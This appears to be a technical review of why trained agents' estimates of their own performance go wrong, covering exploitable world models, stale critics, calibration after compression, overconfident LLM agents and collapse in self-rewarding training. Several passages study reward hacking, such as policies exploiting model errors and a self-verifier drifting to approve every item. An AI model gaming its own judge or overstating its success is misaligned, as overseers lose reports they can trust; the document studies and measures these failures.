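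*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π earns more in reality and π′ earns more in the model. Switching from π to π′ is then a hidden loss, where the predicted return is the return in the model. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists when the agent can choose from a large, continuous set of policies. The exceptions are models that rank every policy exactly as reality does and trivial cases in which every policy earns the same. The result is limited because the two policies might differ very little or be ones that training would never reach. The paper also shows that the model is safe within some planning horizon if one ignores reversals below a chosen size.

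The horizon matters because errors compound. A model with a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step has an 86% chance of getting through 15 steps without one, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 1,400. Most agents that learn in a world model therefore simulate only 15 to 20 steps at a time.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, deliberately used 1,400 steps. The policy trained only inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. An evaluator then tested it in real games against the game's built-in opponent. Real wins repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates, while the model showed steady progress. During one such collapse, the reward in the model correlated with real wins at only 0.23, and no other quantity that Kieto measured inside the model correlated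 much better. Kills and deaths in real games fell along with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fighting.

The model predicted the right number of tower falls on its original training data, but on the policy's own games it overpredicted them by a factor of 1.79, an error in the policy's favour. The reward also contributed to the collapse. It penalised dying and gave too much credit for safe play, and removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. This is therefore not a pure case of a correct reward with a wrong model. Kieto also tracked real wins instead of the real value of the training reward.

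Kieto stopped the collapses by continuously retraining the model on the policy's newest real games, dropping the death penalty, and adding a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the version with the best real record. The final policy won 70% of its real games on one side of the map, up from 34%. On the other side it won none, but neither did the shipped opponent when it played against itself. With the policy's training method held fixed, the retrained model added about 9 percentage points. The process took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose between versions of the policy.

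## Self-assessment after the policy or the environment has changed

In the cases so far, optimisation moved the policy towards behaviour that the estimate overrates. An agent can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the estimate. For example, a robot's joints may wear out, a developer may compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, or training on a new task may damage performance on an old one. If the estimate stays at its old level, it hides the loss. When only the environment changes, the definition compares the same policy before and after the change instead of comparing two policies.

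### The out-of-date critic

The value of a state depends on what the agent will do from there, so each policy has its own value function. An ordinary critic, however, takes only the state as input, so changing the policy does not change the critic's input for a given state. The critic learned about the policy indirectly, from the returns the policy earned during training.

Suppose a critic correctly forecasts a return of 10 for a policy. A developer then compresses the policy network, and the compressed policy earns only 4. Episodes begin in the same states as before, so the critic's estimate V̂ is still 10, which is now 6 too high. Testing the critic on stored episodes would not reveal the error, because the old policy produced those episodes and the critic forecasts their returns correctly.

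This error is usually small in ordinary training because the critic keeps learning from the latest policy's episodes. It becomes serious when the policy changes after the critic has stopped learning.

One response is to give the critic the policy's parameters as an extra input, so that one network can evaluate many policies, as Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber did in *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020). Large policies have too many parameters for this to scale easily, so *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) replaced the parameters with a compact "fingerprint" of the policy. Such a critic could in principle lower its forecast for a damaged policy. But *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that reusing a critic in this way depends on generalising across nearby policies, and damage may produce a policy unlike any in the critic's training data. Information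 about the policy also wouldn't help if the environment had changed.

### What the prediction errors add up to

An agent that still receives rewards can check its critic. At each step it compares the forecast for the current state with the reward it then receives plus the discounted forecast for the next state:

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

Now add up these errors over an episode, multiplying the error at step t by γ^t. Every forecast after the first appears twice with opposite signs. For example, δ₀ contributes +γV̂(s₁) and γδ₁ contributes −γV̂(s₁). These cancel, and the forecast after the final step is zero, which leaves

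δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V̂(s₀).

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses this identity to estimate how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Averaging it over many episodes of the current policy also measures the critic's error. The average is J − V̂ with true rewards and Ĵ − V̂ with rewards from a reward model.

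In the following example, an episode lasts three steps and γ is 1. The critic's forecasts date from before the damage, when the policy earned 10.

| Step | Critic's forecast | True reward | Error with true reward | Reward-model score | Error with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 + 7 − 10 = −2 | 3 | 3 + 7 − 10 = 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 + 4 − 7 = −2 | 3 | 3 + 4 − 7 = 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 | 3 | 3 + 0 − 4 = −1 |
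| Total | | 4 | −6 | 9 | −1 |

The errors add up to −6, the whole loss, when they are computed with true rewards, but only to −1 with the reward model's scores. The overestimation gap is still 6, but 5 of it comes from the reward model, so the check detects only the remaining 1, which comes from the critic. If the reward model had given the last step 4 instead of 3, the errors would have added up to zero.

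Further training on true rewards lowers the critic's forecast to 4, so the loss becomes visible in V̂. With the reward model's scores, the forecast instead settles at 9, and the errors then average zero even though the forecast is still 5 too high.

The check requires the signed sum of the errors. Developers often track the mean squared error instead, which can be large even for an accurate critic if the game involves a lot of chance. PPO already computes the errors, but it usually multiplies later ones by an additional factor, λ. With λ = 0.95, the total in the example is −5.7 instead of −6. Many implementations also shift the totals so that they average zero in each batch, which removes the signal unless the developer records it first.

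Stopping an episode early hides part of the loss. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives a version of the identity for this case that replaces the rewards still to come with the critic's forecast for the last state reached. In the example, the errors add up to −4 after two steps, because the critic still forecasts 4 for a final step that will earn 2. A chatbot usually receives its only reward at the end of an answer, so a segment that stops early contains no reward.

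Chance also affects the average return. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 1, which is small enough to detect a gap of 6 but not a gap of 1.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test that improves on a simple average. Without using a critic, it compares new rewards with those from a reference set of earlier episodes, giving less weight to the noisier parts of an episode. Suppose an episode has two independent halves, whose rewards have variances of 1 and 9, and the damage lowers both by the same amount. Weighting each half by the inverse of its variance detects the drop with about a third as many episodes as adding the halves together. In simulated control tasks, the test found deterioration faster and more often than three alternatives. But it also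 needs true rewards, and with a reward model's scores it would test only whether Ĵ had fallen.

### What different changes do to the estimate

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by the part of the interaction they alter. These parts include the observations the agent receives, the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions), the reward, and the implementation of the policy, which compression alters. The paper covers performance, not critics, but which part changes also determines what happens to a critic's estimate. The table assumes that episodes start from the same states as before and that the reward model stays fixed.

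| What changes | Critic's forecast at the start | Errors with true rewards | Errors with reward-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Can rise, fall or stay the same | Reveal the critic's error | Unreliable if the reward model reads the altered observations |
| Dynamics | Unchanged | Reveal the loss | Reveal the loss only as far as the scores fall |
| Policy implementation | Unchanged | Reveal the loss | Reveal the loss only as far as the scores fall |
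| Reward | Unchanged | Reveal the loss | Unchanged |

A change in observations alters the critic's input, so its forecast can rise, fall or stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which it stays the same. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases. If the critic forecasts 10 for "left" and 5 for "right", its average forecast is 8.5 before and after the change, regardless of how much reward the agent now gets. No function of the first image alone can detect the change, although the agent may notice it once it moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

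When the dynamics change, the starting state looks normal and the effects appear later. In one benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues analyse, a PPO agent controlling the simulated runner HalfCheetah earned a return of 5,751 without noise and 3,790 with random noise added to its actions. The critic receives the same starting state in both cases, so its initial forecast would not reflect any of the 34% loss. Noise of the same nominal size in the observations reduced the return to 901, though equal noise levels aren't necessarily equally severe.

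An agent can detect changed dynamics without any rewards. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a separate network to predict a process from its past, and treated growing prediction errors as a sign that the dynamics had changed. This method does not show whether the change has made the agent perform worse.

A change in the reward is the hardest kind to detect from inside the system. Suppose a company that wanted long, detailed answers now wants short ones. The chatbot writes the same answers as before, so the reward model's scores and the critic's forecasts don't change. The true return falls, but only new judgements from the company can reveal the loss.

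### When actor and critic disagree

The policy and the critic can respond differently to the same change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a PPO agent in CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally went past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

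The critic had also learned to predict return from the wrong cue. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The predicted return would therefore rise as the agent approached a wall with no coin beside it, as if the agent were about to succeed.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's forecast peaked just before the wall, so a policy that maximized this forecast would have stopped there. The agent instead went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

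An observer could treat such a disagreement as a warning, since the agent was taking actions that lowered its own predicted return. But with a solid wall, the policy and the critic would have agreed and both been wrong. The prediction errors would also have revealed the failure slowly. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 at the wall, γ is 0.99, and the agent waits there without reward. Each step produces an error of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and after 20 steps the discounted errors add up to only about −1.8, out of an eventual total of −10.

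Research on generalisation suggests why the two networks diverge. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) found that on tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained on bootstrapped targets generalised less well between states than policies trained directly. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained on more game levels did better on new levels but had larger critic errors at the end of training. It argues that accurate forecasts on a few levels rely on incidental details of those levels. A low critic error in training is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts will be accurate elsewhere.

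### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An agent's confidence estimate may not drop when its inputs become unfamiliar, because the estimate is also the output of a trained network, and training constrains it only on familiar inputs. For example, suppose a classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), fitted to examples with x between −2 and 2. Its confidence is 98% at x = 2 and 99.9999998% at x = 10, where it had no examples. The formula depends on the distance from the boundary between the two classes, not on how much training data was nearby.

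A confidence estimate is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Compression makes it possible to test how changing a model affects its calibration, because the questions stay the same. Quantisation compresses a network by storing its weights at lower precision, and pruning does so by removing weights or whole layers.

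*Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured the calibration error of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The error was 0.182 at 16-bit precision and 0.332 at 4 bits, where accuracy had dropped but confidence in the chosen answer had not. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the error rose less, from 0.240 to 0.284. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) likewise found that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as more attention layers were removed from Mistral and Llama models.

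A model's confidence sometimes falls when it is compressed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence changed little, but was slightly lower at 4 bits in most cases. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation reduced confidence in the correct answers. So some of the damage may be visible in the model's confidence, depending on the model and the task.

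Averages can also conceal losses on particular questions. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Even at mild settings, where standard measures suggested little damage, 22% to 35% of previously correct answers to factual questions became wrong. Under mild to moderate compression, the models' median confidence in these new errors was about 0.4 to 0.6. Calibration error tended to fall under compression. It fell most in models that had collapsed, because a model that is almost always wrong is well calibrated if it is also rarely confident.

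Asking a model whether it has been degraded doesn't help much. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) used 240 differently worded or ordered questions to ask four models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantised and at what precision. The answers were much the same at 8 bits as at 16. Some changed at 4 bits, but inconsistently, and showing the models their own earlier text made no consistent difference. Yet a linear classifier that read the activations for a prompt's last token could tell 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy after the first quantised layer. The same approach applied to the generated text scored just under 40%, compared with 33% for guessing.

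### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Language-model agents can state their probability of success in words, and this probability is another predicted return if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model wrote a patch, and a second copy, which could read the code but not run tests, estimated the chance that the patch worked. The researchers also asked for estimates before any work had begun.

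| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | Ranking score, before the work | Ranking score, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score, AUROC, is the probability that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Forecasts made after seeing the finished patch seem to have separated successes from failures slightly less well, though with 100 tasks the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. Forecasts made during the work usually fell as it progressed, in 97% of cases for Claude, but by similar amounts whether the agent eventually succeeded or failed.

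These models are about a year old, and a constant overestimate would not in any case hide a decline, because the forecast would still fall when success did. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared forecasts on two sets of command-line tasks, one harder than the other. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success fell. The overestimate grew from 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. By the definition used here, this loss is visible but understated. The task descriptions gave the models evidence of the extra difficulty, but they would give a model damaged by compression no evidence of the damage.

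General self-knowledge may not help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what language models say about themselves is largely generic rather than specific to the model speaking, and found no detectable improvement in self-knowledge with capability. A forecast based on what language models can usually do would stay the same if one model got worse.

Experience of failure helps some models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, and told the model the result of each one it accepted. Every model's average forecast of its success rate stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mostly because they accepted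 fewer contracts, not because they had become better at choosing between them. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models could accurately repeat performance figures they were given but struggled to form reliable assessments from their own interactions.

### When self-assessment remains informative

Self-assessment is most useful when the agent has gathered evidence about the result. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their confidence at every step of long web-research and expert-question tasks. Confidence at the final step ranked successes above failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60. Agents often changed their line of search, so their earlier confidence referred to a plan they later dropped. The results may differ from those for the coding agents because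 a research agent can check a candidate answer against the question's clues, whereas the patch reviewers couldn't run the code.

Scores that pool all the steps of a task can exaggerate how well an agent predicts whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an untrained agent with 7 billion parameters had a pooled AUROC of 0.784 on household tasks in a text-based simulator, even though it forecast exactly 0.50 at the start of every task. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so a signal that only counts steps can look predictive.

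Forecasts that rank tasks well can be useful even if they are too high or too low on average, because a developer can correct them using known outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts this way and reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58, which means they ranked tasks only slightly better than chance, so the corrected forecasts must mostly stay close to the average success rate of 35%. If damage to the model later lowered that rate to 20%, the forecasts would probably stay near 35% until someone corrected them again using new outcomes.

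Changing the question can add information. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a forecast, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but the instruction only lowered GPT's forecasts, all by about the same amount. *Bits or permutations?* asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders and averaged the probabilities. This reduced the smaller model's 4-bit calibration error from 0.332 to 0.087, because a damaged model's answer often depended on the order, and the disagreement lowered its average confidence.

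Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to judge whether they could solve a problem, and the skill carried over to the unfamiliar settings they tested. Because the training could change which problems a model could solve, they compared its judgements with its ability after training. Izawa and colleagues trained models to report their own numerical precision from their internal activations. The models learned to do this within about 600 steps, but the skill did not carry over to quantisation methods absent from training, or even to a familiar method with a different group size (the number of weights that share one scaling factor).

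## Agents trained on their own judgements

A model's judgement of its own answers can also serve as the reward that trains it. Reasoning models usually learn from problems with known answers, which a program compares with each attempt. Known answers are expensive to collect, and for problems at the limit of human expertise nobody may have them. Several methods therefore take the reward from the model itself:

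- Majority voting samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that match the most common one.
- Confidence rewards favour text to which the model assigns a high probability.
- Self-verification prompts the model to check its own answer and rewards the answer if the verdict is yes.

When an agent trains on its own judgements, its average reward is a predicted return, calculated without information about the true return. The training can still improve the agent, but only if its judgements are right often enough and stay right as the agent changes.

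### Better answers or a more lenient judge

With a separate, frozen reward model, the predicted return rises only if the policy's answers change. When the policy is also the judge, each update can change both the answers and the scoring. Write S(π, ρ) for the average score that judge ρ gives to the answers of policy π. If training turns model π₀ into π₁, the measured reward changes by

S(π₁, π₁) − S(π₀, π₀) = [S(π₁, π₀) − S(π₀, π₀)] + [S(π₁, π₁) − S(π₁, π₀)].

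The left bracket is the effect of the new answers, as scored by the old judge. The right bracket is the effect of the new judge on those same answers. Suppose a model approves 70% of its own answers before training and 95% afterwards, but the old version would approve only 65% of the new answers. The measured reward has risen by 25 points, with −5 from the answers and +30 from the more lenient judge.

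A positive left bracket doesn't prove the answers are better, because the old judge may also have been wrong. A majority vote can cause a complete loss even if the judge doesn't change.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. With enough votes, the wrong answer nearly always wins. Training then gives the wrong answer a reward of 1 and the right answer a reward of 0.

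If training also includes a KL penalty of strength β towards the current policy, the optimal update raises the majority answer's probability from p to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. The table shows this model and a second one that starts with the right answer at 0.6.

| Round | Agreement with the majority, both models | Accuracy, wrong majority | Accuracy, right majority |
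|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The measured reward is identical for both models, so a developer can't use it to tell success from failure. The policy has moved towards the answer that the vote already favoured. The judge has not become more lenient, since the most common answer stays the same throughout.

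He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share. Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum at each step, so convergence takes longer. They also used a confidence reward to train a model separately on each of 25 maths problems. Training changed the correctness of the model's top answer on only three problems. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

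If training makes a model always give its initial majority answer to each problem, its accuracy ends up equal to the share of problems on which that answer is right. Training therefore raises accuracy if this share is higher than the average accuracy of a single answer before training. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.6 on 60 problems and 0.4 on another 40. Accuracy then rises from 52% to 60%. With 30 problems at 0.6 and 70 at 0.4, it falls from 46% to 30%.

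In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) happen to test the rule. They chose 128 maths problems so that the most common answer was right on half of them, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by majority vote. Single-answer accuracy rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% the rule predicts.

### How different rewards fail

On larger sets of problems, the improvement doesn't last. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority voting did at least as well as training with the correct answers. Later, test accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of votes, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about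 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

They also compared five rewards, each with its own tuned settings:

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
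| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest, with no collapse during one pass through the data.

The very short answers and the repetition both follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the probability of a 10-token answer is 0.35 and that of a 100-token answer is about 0.00003. Using this product as the reward gives short answers an advantage even when the model is equally sure of every token. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that advantage but rewards padding. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 have an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 80 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises the average to −0.05, although the added text is worthless.

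Majority voting avoids both problems because it compares only final answers, which probably explains why it fails more slowly. Its failures are also harder to notice in the text because the reasoning can stay sensible. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model trained by majority vote had to simplify a continued fraction and add the numerator and denominator of the result. It correctly reached 109/33 and the sum 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

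### How collapse spreads across problems

The rule based on initial majorities can't explain that answer. If every problem kept its first majority answer, the accuracy of the majority answers would not change, but Zhang and colleagues found that it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

When He and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated some sizes with three random seeds, and training never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. They attribute this to a small set changing the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 nats, about half the value with 512.

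Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific mechanism. In Ding's mathematical model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects all of them. In a language model, v could be a general preference for a particular number or format. The constant λ sets how strongly v acts on each problem.

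With three votes per problem, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the current probability of plus. The push is towards plus when p is above one half and towards minus when it is below. Suppose half the problems lean towards plus and the other half lean equally strongly towards minus, so their effects on v cancel. A chance imbalance in the samples then shifts all the problems slightly towards plus. As long as the probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.79, this shift strengthens the push on the problems that lean towards plus and weakens it on those that lean towards minus, so v moves further towards plus. Outside that range, the effect reverses and the shift shrinks.

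With N problems, each u_i receives 1/N of the training, while every problem contributes to v. Adding problems therefore makes the agent take longer to become confident on each one, which gives the shared bias more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, roughly proportional to 1/λ², the bias dominates and every problem ends with the same answer.

In one set of simulations, the majority was right on 80% of problems at the start, and the critical number was about 540. Above that number, agreement rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. Simulated models that started confident on every problem never collapsed.

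Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. One version was designed to cancel any bias common to all inputs, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. This is good evidence that collapse in this network requires a shared direction.

The theory is much less reliable as a forecast. Predictions based on the untrained network were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. The theory predicted almost no risk for one network because of its high initial confidence, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, so the match with the dataset sizes that He and colleagues found is suggestive but not yet a test of the theory.

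### What exploration can preserve

An obvious response is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang analysed how strong such a reward must be on a single problem. In the simplest case, each sample earns the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term with coefficient c pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all n answers. There are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, the policy ends up committed to one answer.
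- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up uniform.
- If c is between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

For ten answers the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only how fast the policy collapses.

For majority voting, they studied a bonus for rare answers. If m of the G samples share an answer, each of them earns an extra c·log(G/m). Near collapse, a typical mixed group has G − 1 samples of the leading answer and one of another. The leading samples each earn 1 + c·log(G/(G − 1)), and the odd one earns c·log G. The odd one scores higher if

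c > 1/log(G − 1),

which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

The coefficient the bonus needs also depends on when the algorithm adds it. Group relative policy optimization usually divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. This deviation is small near collapse, so the division enlarges the majority reward. It does not enlarge a bonus added afterwards, which therefore needs a coefficient about two to three times as large as a bonus added before the division.

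Hwang and Hwang checked this on their 128 maths problems with c = 0.6. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. Adding the bonus after the division made little difference (62% to 77%), but adding it before reduced the share to 2% or less.

The bonus kept right answers available without making the model choose them more often. With it, 71% of problems had a right answer among 32 samples, compared with 56% without it. But single-answer accuracy was 36.5%, well below the 48.1% from plain majority voting. A bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most likely on a single problem. In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, it would stop the right answer from disappearing but would never make it the more likely one.

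The surviving answers are useful only if something else can pick them out. When a separate reward model chose among 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% after training with the bonus, 52.6% after training without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. For this purpose, no training would have been better.

Ding tested a related bonus that keeps the answers balanced across a batch of problems. It stopped the Transformer from giving every input the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance, and the answers followed a balanced pattern unrelated to the task.

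### A model that verifies its own answers

In self-verification, training can directly make the judge more lenient. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts with explicit requirements, such as a number of bullet points or a forbidden word. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist. The model in training wrote an answer and then judged whether it met each item, and the reward was based on the share of items it approved. Dash and colleagues measured true performance with IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program marks.

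Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the verifier drifts towards approving every item whether or not the answer satisfies it. They give two causes. First, the verifier shares the writer's weaknesses, so it is most likely to misjudge the answers the model tends to write. Second, both roles use the same parameters, so an update that makes the verifier more permissive raises the reward just as well as one that improves the answers.

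When the starting model acted as a fixed verifier for a separate policy, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The model was a poor judge, but using it did no visible damage while it stayed fixed. This suggests that most of the 19-point fall came from letting training alter the judge, although the fixed-verifier run was only half as long.

Their remedy, Soft-SVeRL, adds three safeguards:

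- The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also trains as a verifier, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Training ignores items in between.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on items with at least one yes vote, when the answer as a whole has failed the checklist.

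With three votes per item and only the labelled examples for verifier training, the score reached 74.8%, or 75.6% with a weaker penalty. Adding the recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. These improvements are modest, and the runs lasted only 100 steps, so they can't show that the model would have avoided collapse over 400. The labelled examples also bring in outside information about what counts as correct. If such information is available, a separate verifier may be the better choice. A fixed verifier with 20 billion parameters raised the score to 84.2% in 500 steps.

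### When self-rewarding improves a model

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for repeated training in which the reward is the log-probability of the model's own answer. They count a prompt as a failure if the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, for a small δ. With n samples per round, the share of prompts that fail shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, provided confidence never drops below a fixed minimum.

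"Poor" here means uncertain. Fu and colleagues measure it by

κ = E[ 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer) ],

which is 1 for a fully confident model. The guarantee therefore concerns confidence and doesn't mention correctness. The model that starts with a wrong answer at 0.6 satisfies it perfectly, as κ falls from 1.67 to 1 while accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The theorem becomes a guarantee of better answers only with the further assumption that the most likely answer is usually right.

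That assumption often holds well enough for a short run to help. When He and colleagues applied majority voting to a test set of 40 competition problems, accuracy improved and then stayed stable on those problems and on a different test. Accuracy on other tests improved even when they trained on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong. A model that is confident in wrong answers to the training problems can still be confident in right answers elsewhere, where greater confidence helps. Part of the improvement may also come from learning the expected answer format, which earlier work had identified as a source of early gains.

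Co-rewarding makes the majority vote harder to exploit by taking it from a different source. In one version, a separate model rephrases every question, and the majority answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. Training was stable on 7,500 maths problems but collapsed on a harder set of about 14,000. In another version, the votes come from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model. This second version was stable on both sets, and its labels became more accurate during training.

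The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and AIME contains problems from a difficult competition.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| Majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 | 9.2 |
| Majority vote of a slow teacher | 91.9 | 77.8 | 14.3 |
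| Correct answers | 85.1 | 83.6 | 20.6 |

The slow teacher clearly beats ordinary voting, and on the easiest test it also beats training with correct answers. On the harder tests, where the model's majority answer is less likely to be right, training with correct answers is still clearly better.

The teacher delays the feedback loop but doesn't break it, because its weights still follow the student's. At the start of training, they move 1% of the way towards the student's at each step, which would cover half the distance to a fixed student in 69 steps. By the end, the rate is 0.01%, and covering half the distance would take about 7,000 steps. The runs lasted only about 300 steps, so they don't show what would happen once the teacher had time to take on a flaw the student had learned.

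Across these experiments, self-rewarding helps as long as the judge scores the policy's right answers above its wrong ones, even as training changes both judge and policy. With majority voting, the most common answer must be right more often than a typical single answer. With self-verification, it helps if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested such a case with Countdown puzzles, in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The accuracy of the model's verdicts dropped around step 200 but then recovered, and the true reward rose throughout. An arithmetic check probably leaves less room for leniency than a judgement about a piece of writing.

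An easy check is not enough if the model doesn't carry it out properly. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two verification prompts that He and colleagues tried. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

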